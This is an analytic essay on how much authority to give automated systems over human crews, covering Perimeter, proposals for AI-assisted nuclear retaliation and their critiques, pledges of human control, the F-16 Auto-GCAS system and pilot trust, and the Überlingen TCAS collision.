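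Suppose that a crew and a machine disagree about whether the machine should act, and that the machine is right in 80% of such disagreements. Suppose also that every wrong decision does 100 units of harm. A crew that always overrides the machine is wrong 80% of the time, so the average harm is 80 units. A crew that never overrides it is wrong 20% of the time, so the average harm is 20 units. Now suppose that the two-key procedure stops half of the machine's errors and a tenth of its correct actions. The errors that get through do an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm, and stopping correct actions does 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. The total is 18 units, slightly less than the 20 with no veto.

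That advantage of 2 depends on every number in the example. In general, the procedure costs

(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) × *A* + *p* × *w* × *B*,

where *p* is the machine's chance of being right in a disagreement, *s* is the share of its errors that the procedure stops, *w* is the share of its correct actions that the procedure stops, *A* is the cost of a wrong action and *B* is the cost of stopping a right one. Changing one assumption at a time gives these average costs:

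| Change to the example | Always override | Never override | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Machine is right 90% of the time | 90 | 10 | 14 |
| Procedure stops half of all actions, right or wrong | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Procedure adds a delay that costs 5 | 80 | 20 | 23 |
| A wrong action costs 1,000 | 80 | 200 | 108 |

If the machine is right in more than about 83% of its disagreements with the crew, and the other figures stay the same, the best choice is to have no veto rather than to use the procedure. A machine can be right 99% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a skilled crew, so peacetime tests that measure only overall accuracy can't settle which arrangement is best.

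Making revocation difficult also doesn't help by itself. A procedure that stops right and wrong actions equally often is worse than no veto, however rarely anyone completes it. The difficulty helps only if people who are right are much more likely to complete the procedure than people who are wrong. Requiring people to give a reason or persuade a second officer probably has that effect. Requiring them to pull a stiff lever mostly favors people who are physically strong.

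When a wrong action carries a loss of 1,000, the policy with the lowest loss is to override the machine every time, which amounts to giving it no authority. Launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm is an extreme example of such an action. But the table includes only the losses from errors, not the effect on an enemy, who may attack because the crew can stop the machine. Advocates of automatic retaliation think this effect can outweigh the risk of error.

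### Perimeter and its duty officers

A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons is weak because firing back saves nobody once the enemy's missiles have landed, and the leaders who would give the order may be dead. The Soviet Union dealt with the second problem by building Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

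Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a history of the system, that Perimeter went on duty in 1985 with three officers deep under the Ural Mountains. If ordered to fire, it would launch command missiles that broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could then fire even if their crews were dead. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) date its deployment to the late 1980s and cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who described it as improved and still working.

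Accounts differ on how much the officers had to decide. In some, the loss of contact leads straight to the launch of the command missiles, with no mention of anyone in the bunker. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who spent his career on nuclear command systems, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. According to an article about him in West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The accounts are compatible if the launch codes went out automatically after people had decided. This seems the better reading because Yarynich had first-hand knowledge.

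If so, Perimeter was fixed-rule automation that never overruled anyone. Its rules determined when authority moved and to whom, but the officers who received it could still refuse. The Soviet leaders' advance commitment therefore depended on those officers' willingness to follow the plan.

The system's secrecy also undermined it as a threat, because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity" for this reason. The American public learned about the system in detail from a magazine report in 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009) titled its summary *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*, after a complaint in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that the Soviets had told nobody about such a weapon.

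Perimeter had another possible purpose, which secrecy did not undermine. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, write that it let Soviet leaders wait out a first strike without losing the ability to respond. Leaders who are confident of that have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Used this way, Perimeter resembled Ulysses's ropes more than a burned bridge, because it protected the leaders from their own haste.

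On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and didn't report it as an attack. The false alarm would not have met Perimeter's conditions even if nobody had questioned it, because no bomb had exploded. A trigger that requires explosions is much harder to set off by mistake than one that responds to a warning, but it can't save anyone from the first strike.

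### The proposal for an American counterpart

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system that would respond to a warning of attack, because they were concerned that leaders had less and less time to decide. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and the article quotes an engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six. A president might be unable to absorb the warning, choose a response and transmit an order in that time.

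The article discusses three other solutions: forces that can absorb a first strike and still respond, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and deployments that put Russia and China under the same time pressure. The fourth is an AI system that the president instructs beforehand. It would detect an attack, choose the pre-approved response that fits, and order forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes far beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack. They also acknowledge that AI fails often, and that it can't learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go.

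In their 2024 article's version, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the processing of warnings and show the president the pre-chosen response that best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

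Lowther and McGiffin write that having the president choose the responses in advance avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is true in manual mode, where the machine advises. In automatic mode, the machine decides whether an attack is happening and which scenario it resembles, and a mistake about either could start a nuclear war. An attack that falls between two scenarios would get a response the president chose for a different situation.

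The revocation dilemma also applies. If the president can switch back to manual at any moment, an adversary may expect a frightened president to do so, and automatic mode adds little to the threat. Without that option, nobody can stop a response to a false alarm. The articles don't specify whether the president could switch back. Requiring the algorithms to agree reduces the risk from a fault in one of them, but not from bad data that misleads them all. Whenever they disagree, the decision goes back to people who supposedly have no time to make it.

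O'Brien (2019), a weapons analyst, replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* and thought the time problem was exaggerated. Hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, so they give leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can hit ports, but it can't reach the Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but that was also true during the Cold War, and American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

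O'Brien's second objection is that the system might not have reliable information. Players can see every piece on a Go board, whereas an adversary can feed false data to intelligence sensors before a crisis and destroy the sensors once fighting starts. People would struggle with this too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better. If designers make the system cautious enough to ignore missing or odd data, it no longer solves the speed problem.

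He does support AI as an aid to analysts. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that linked such images sooner would help leaders without giving the machine any authority.

O'Brien prefers to deal with the risk of a dead or unreachable president through mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a "Letter of Last Resort" on missile submarines. Britain already uses such letters, in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. Like Lowther and McGiffin's preselected responses, the letters fix the response in advance, but a commander decides whether the government has been destroyed and has days to look for signs that it survives.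 If the submarines survive, a machine that decides in minutes seems unnecessary.

The remaining argument is that an automatic response would deter better. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the system halves it. It would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If launching by mistake is as bad as being attacked, the system must make that mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average to do more good than harm. Engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95% confident of that from experience alone. They could simulate those years, but the simulated attacks and false alarms would be guesses about events that have mostly never happened.

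### Do automatic threats frighten people more?

Handing the launch decision to a computer could make a nuclear threat more believable, because a computer wouldn't hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this deterrence argument on the people such a threat would target. They call automated launch extremely dangerous and don't recommend it, but they worry that an aggressor might adopt it anyway.

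The draft paper *Out of the Loop* (2025) first reported three survey experiments conducted in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

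The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and dropped the sentences saying whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. The third, in October 2024, used this weaker wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

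| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia launches if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

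In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation didn't significantly change how threatening people found Russia in general, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

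The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to cross the line when a machine controlled the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but this is one significant result out of three from a small sample, and reading both versions side by side may have drawn the MPs' attention to the difference.

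Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimates of the chance of a launch about seven times as much as automating it did. The draft reports that they put the chance at 34.3% after a vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after an automated one.

The fear of accidents is a problem for the theory, because a threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points if it didn't. If the two answers are comparable, complying reduced the perceived risk no more under the automated threat than under the human one. The extra opposition to crossing the line may have come from a general fear of the machine rather than a stronger incentive to comply.

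The experiments also tell everyone that the system is real and switched on, but convincing an adversary of this is the hardest part of commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss the problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. A government won't show an enemy its launch software, because the enemy might find a weakness, and it has a reason to bluff if it gains from the threat. They think that even a suspicion of automation could make an adversary more cautious, but they did not test how strong that suspicion would have to be. They call the effects "meaningful but modest".

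### Pledges to keep humans in control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have each made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such decisions. This statement is weaker than a prohibition, and a later Congress can change it.

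In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. Their joint political statement did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. In War on the Rocks in June 2026, Scharre and Michael Depp called it a valuable first step that still needed a lot of work.

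Non-nuclear states have asked for more. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* into nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations summary of the vote. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

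The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", a term that covers warning sensors and data links as well as the decision to launch. A government could accept that a person must order a launch and still reject oversight of everything else, which may be part of why three states that have pledged human control voted against the resolution. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

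Formal arms control weakened further in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February, and a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. In September, however, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

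In November, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same month, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but had not formally committed to renouncing them.

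One obstacle is that governments have not agreed on what they would be promising. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI found little clarity on national positions or on terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Most definitions of a human in control would cover a president with six minutes to decide, one recommended option and a high-confidence AI assessment.

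In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pledges protect formal authority but don't settle who holds real authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried about real authority. He argued in his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the gravest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, rather than from direct authority over the weapons. That AI may be outside the nuclear system, since conventional intelligence and planning software also shapes what leaders think is happening.

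The pledges are themselves attempts at self-binding, but governments can revoke them at will. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among nuclear-armed states not to automate launch, which each state would also write into its own law. They would also have states publicly threaten sanctions against any state caught building such a system. These measures would increase the penalties for breaking the promise, but Schwartz and Horowitz concede that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Software is harder to monitor than missile silos, which inspectors can count, because a government can change it overnight.

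A physical barrier would depend less on promises. Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, suggests in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A firebreak could protect a country from its own software even without foreign inspection, provided commanders could not easily switch it off in a crisis.

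## Fighter pilots and the system that pulls their aircraft away from the ground

The US Air Force has more than ten years of experience with a system that takes the controls from fighter pilots, whereas nobody can test automatic nuclear retaliation on real attacks. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies an F-16 away from the ground when its software calculates that the aircraft is about to crash. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task, or have blacked out in a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

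Auto-GCAS is fixed-rule automation, and it overrules the pilot in the strict sense.

### Taking control and giving it back

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation the software repeats throughout the flight. Inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion, places the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain. The software projects the aircraft's path over the map and builds a profile of the ground the aircraft could reach from its present position and manoeuvre. It also models the escape it would fly if it took over, and checks how close that escape would come to the ground. When almost no room is left, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

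Before an automatic pull-up, two arrowheads called chevrons move in from the sides of the head-up display, the glass panel in the pilot's line of sight. They meet when the pull-up begins, so a pilot who is paying attention can pull up first.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that pilots can also switch the system off. Defence Blog reports that it has an override as well, so a pilot who is awake can overrule it. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, but also isn't making any judgement that it would protect. The difficult case is a disoriented pilot who is sure that the system is wrong, though the recovery lasts only a few seconds, which leaves little time to fight it. The off switch matters more in practice, because a squadron that distrusts the system can turn it off before takeoff.

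### Why avoiding nuisances ranked above avoiding crashes

The engineers gave Auto-GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. They put collisions last because they had seen ground-warning systems fail. Those systems sounded so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off, and even a correct warning was useless to a pilot who had blacked out. A Pentagon study in 2005–06 found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Limiting unnecessary interventions was therefore also a way to prevent crashes, since pilots would have less reason to turn the system off.

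To do that, the Auto-GCAS team had to define a nuisance. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but the team used time. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. In nearly all conditions, pilots would accept a takeover up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard recovery would still just clear the ground, and they regarded anything earlier as interference. They also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, because a gentle one would have to start sooner.

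Those 1.5 seconds have to allow for all of the system's errors. The map may be slightly wrong, the sensors may misplace the aircraft, and the aircraft may respond a little differently from the model. At 200 metres per second, an aircraft covers 300 metres in that time. If the combined uncertainty is larger than that, the software has to either act earlier than pilots will accept or risk acting too late to avoid the ground.

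The same figure rules out a warning. Earlier research had found that even pilots who are aware of the situation need at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning would therefore have to sound at least half a second too early for pilots, who would regard it as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible and that the designer must automate the recovery. This argument for letting a machine overrule people is surprising because it starts from the pilots' own wish to be left alone for as long as possible.

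Acting late also reduces false interventions, as it does with automatic braking. A pilot who has seen the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so one who hasn't pulled up is probably unaware of the ground or unconscious. But acting late leaves little margin for error, and the designers aimed to prevent 98% rather than all of the crashes in the historical record.

### Thirty years of development

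Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The early system used a radar altimeter instead of a digital map, which was added in the early 1990s. By 1996 the Air Force had no money left for the project, so the team found a partner in Sweden. The Swedish partner helped pay for and run the tests that produced the nuisance criterion and a version of the system that covered the aircraft's full range of flight.

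Pilots' pride was part of the obstacle. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash. One saying was that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Advocates therefore marketed Auto-GCAS as a combat improvement as well as a safety device. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of ASASI slides for air-safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from the pilot community.

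The decisive push came from the Secretary of Defense, who in 2003 ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–06 study concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The command also reports that the laboratory's tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If real flying were like those tests, engineers could be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in about 550 pull-ups. That figure doesn't cover nuisance pull-ups, which the system performs correctly but the pilot doesn't need. F-16 squadrons began using the system in 2014, and by 2016 more than 600 aircraft had it.

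### How squadrons came to accept it

The people who built and tested Auto-GCAS liked it before the squadrons had it. Niedober's team surveyed 15 engineers, nearly all of them flight-test engineers, and interviewed 12. When asked how much automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, 80% of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. So did 65% of the test pilots who answered the same question. This is good evidence that the engineers understood the test pilots, but weak evidence about ordinary pilots, who had not spent years on the project.

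Two papers report interviews with 15 test pilots, apparently the same group in both. Lyons and colleagues found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the advance notice from the chevrons and a manoeuvre that resembled what they would have flown themselves. In Koltai and colleagues' paper, 11 of the pilots marked on a graph how their trust had changed. They tended to start with much less trust than the system deserved and end slightly below the ideal level, which they attributed to "healthy skepticism". Several thought that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. A pilot who thinks this might still leave the system on, but has little reason to put up with it if it becomes a nuisance.

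The volunteers in both papers had helped to develop the system, and Koltai's team warns that this may have made their answers too favourable. A larger study of operational F-16 pilots, from 2015 to 2018, avoids that problem. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises its three rounds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
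| Trust in Auto-GCAS | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them more uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flying or for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another's aircraft to inspect it. The delegation was not yet stable, because these units had quietly revoked the authority that headquarters had granted the system.

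The errors reduced trust less than they might have, apparently because pilots learned what had caused them. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports from the first-year interviews that trust held up better when pilots attributed faults to hardware problems. Pilots also said that an activation did not damage their reputation, which the researchers had not anticipated. Fighter pilots prize self-reliance, and one who expected ridicule after each rescue would have had a good reason to turn the system off.

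Usefulness seems to have mattered more than ease of use. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, which analyzed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful the pilots thought the system was and their use of it. Ease of use had only a moderate relationship with perceived usefulness.

Stories of saves then won over pilots whom test statistics had not persuaded. Lyons describes a video of a student's rescue as the "tipping point" in the second year, and by the third it was "kind of legendary". Air Force Reserve Command recounts how a rescued pilot with the call sign Ocho and his instructor, from an Arizona squadron that trains F-16 pilots from several countries, visited Edwards Air Force Base. They met the test community in an auditorium named after a test pilot who had died in 2001 when he flew an F-16 without the system into the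 ground.

Vivid stories can mislead people as easily as inform them. Koltai's team had earlier come across gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but the aircraft that crashed didn't have the system. The squadrons were fortunate that the first famous video showed a success. If it had shown a pull-up that wrecked an aircraft, pilots would have spread it just as fast, and the 1,670 successful tests might not have helped much.

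Pilots also got to know the manoeuvre by triggering it themselves. The F-16 upgrade included a pilot-activated recovery system, a button that makes the computer level the aircraft. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, the flight surgeon Jedick describes a demonstration at about 20,000 feet in which the crew rolled upside down and dived before the pilot pressed the button. By the second year, pilots had instructions to use the button in training. Lyons thinks this made them more familiar with the system, and that using the button operationally also raised their trust in the automatic version.

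The study can't separate the effects of the saves, the button, the better training and the technical fixes, because they all arrived over the same three years. The number of survey respondents also fell by almost half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less likely to keep answering. Still, the change is large and fits what the units did, since pilots who had flown with the system off were now learning about it in the standard curriculum.

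### Whether pilots fly differently

Designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before and never rely on Auto-GCAS to save them. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it.

The chevrons are the most likely cause, since they show a pilot how near the aircraft is to the last safe moment. Test pilots argued over whether the display should show them by default. Developmental testers, who check that a system works, mostly wanted them off because they might encourage riskier flying, while operational testers, who check that it is useful to squadrons, mostly wanted them on. Ho and colleagues also concluded that the cue could change how operational pilots fly. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots in training and operations were using the chevrons to help with strafing, which means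 diving at a target on the ground and firing the aircraft's gun.

Bolder flying isn't necessarily bad, because a pilot who knows exactly where the limit is may fly more safely near it than one who is guessing. And if the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often for as many to die as before. But the 98% comes from past emergencies, and the calculation fails if bolder flying creates different ones, such as a dive so close to the ground that an ordinary sensor error uses up the whole margin. Koltai's team proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew, which would be much better evidence than pilots' impressions of themselves.

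### The record, and the move to the F-35

AFRL credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. In an earlier article, AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and noted that the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety had recommended giving such systems greater priority.

Counting an incident as a save depends partly on an estimate of what would have happened without Auto-GCAS. Popular Science reported eight cases in one year in which US Air Force pilots blacked out under high g-forces but nobody was hurt and no aircraft was damaged. Some of those pilots were in training aircraft without Auto-GCAS, so pilots sometimes wake up in time on their own. But Auto-GCAS takes over only when it is almost too late to recover, so a pilot who is still unconscious at that point would very probably have died without it.

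The count also leaves out unnecessary activations, which the surveys suggest were not rare. If about 34% of the 77 pilots in the third-year survey had experienced an activation, that is 26 people, more than twice the number of pilots officially saved across the whole fleet to date. More than half of those 26 must have had activations that were not counted as saves. Some probably came in real danger that the pilot would have escaped unaided in the last second and a half, and others were nuisances. Lyons reports growing concern in the second year about a new kind of nuisance activation, and by the third year engineers had a fix on the way. He thinks pilots tolerated the problem because they understood it and could predict when it would occur. In Giardina's Air Force article, *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons says only that the system "does not interfere very often".

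A count of saves also leaves out crashes that happened with the system switched on. A complete assessment would need both those crashes and the number of false interventions per flying hour. The rate of false interventions most affects whether pilots leave such a system on.

The F-35 got the system much faster than the F-16 had. Asia Times reports that test flights began at Edwards in 2018, and that units in Florida and Utah started installing it on the F-35A seven years ahead of schedule. AFRL dates the transition to 2019. Older F-16s with analogue flight controls were to get the system after the F-35. The main uncertainty had been whether pilots would tolerate it, and experience with the F-16 had settled that. Lyons's laboratory has since run similar studies with the F-35 and helicopter communities. The F-16 system remains in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on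 the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician in New Mexico servicing its components in March 2026.

### How far the case generalises

Auto-GCAS shows that people with strong professional pride will let a machine take over from them, but its task makes acceptance unusually easy. Pilots and designers both want to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, so a pilot who is overruled would endorse the aim a few seconds later. Automatic controls in airliners largely share that advantage, but automatic fire from a warship does not, because a mistake may harm strangers.

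The results are also easy to check. Flight recordings show where the aircraft was heading and where the ground was, so a squadron can usually establish whether a pull-up was necessary. Much of the growth in trust depended on this, because people who watch a video of a save trust the system more only if they agree that it prevented a crash. By contrast, when a machine chooses a target, investigators may never establish whether the person hit was a combatant, so a crew could go on trusting a system that was often wrong.

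An intervention lasts a few seconds, and the pilot can usually resume the mission afterward. An unnecessary intervention therefore does little enough harm to be forgiven, unlike a missile fired by mistake.

Engineers could measure the 1.5 seconds in peacetime tests and expect the figure to hold in service, because terrain doesn't adapt to the rule. The most important difference in war is that an enemy can adapt and try to deceive. If an enemy could trigger a pull-up at will, the rule that made the aircraft predictable to its pilot would also make it predictable to a gunner.

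The method used to develop Auto-GCAS should transfer to other settings more easily than the result. Designers can measure when competent operators act, set the system to trigger later than that, let people practise the takeover voluntarily and explain each fault to them. But the method needs a task with a last safe moment that software can calculate, such as braking a car. Choosing which casualty to treat first usually has no such moment. Auto-GCAS also benefited from flying one manoeuvre under one timing rule, which pilots could learn from a few demonstrations. Operators of an AI system that chooses among many actions would have far fewer chances to see the same behaviour twice.

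## Airliner accidents in which crew and machine disagreed

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) keeps airliners from hitting each other. Unlike Auto-GCAS, which only has to keep one aircraft away from the ground, it has to get two crews to do opposite things within seconds. TCAS follows fixed rules. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that report height, and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew about the other aircraft when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed order such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

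In its basic form, TCAS can't move the controls. Any authority it has over pilots and air traffic controllers has to come from aviation rules, and in 2002 those rules contradicted each other.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's federal air-accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders, radar and radio traffic.

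| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's commander acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
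| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his on-screen conflict warning and his direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He noticed the conflict late. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he believed he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so he didn't know that it had directed the Boeing to descend as well.

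In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU suggested that he may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, doubted that TCAS could override them, or not known that the other crew would receive the opposite command, but could not determine which.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's instruction while the other followed TCAS. Either source would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on it alone. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not also issued instructions.

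TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft here descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes of direction would have made pilots trust the system less. The restriction resembles the late trigger on Auto-GCAS, but here it left TCAS unable to correct its orders when a pilot disobeyed them.

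### Putting the machine above the controller

The Tupolev crew could have found support for either decision in their manual. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory but also ranked obeying controllers among the most important ways to avoid a collision. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, was also inconsistent. It preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in its operating procedures, but in its 1997 training guidance it told pilots to follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a controller.

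Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO then rewrote its procedures. The European rule, which the UK CAA reproduces in *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

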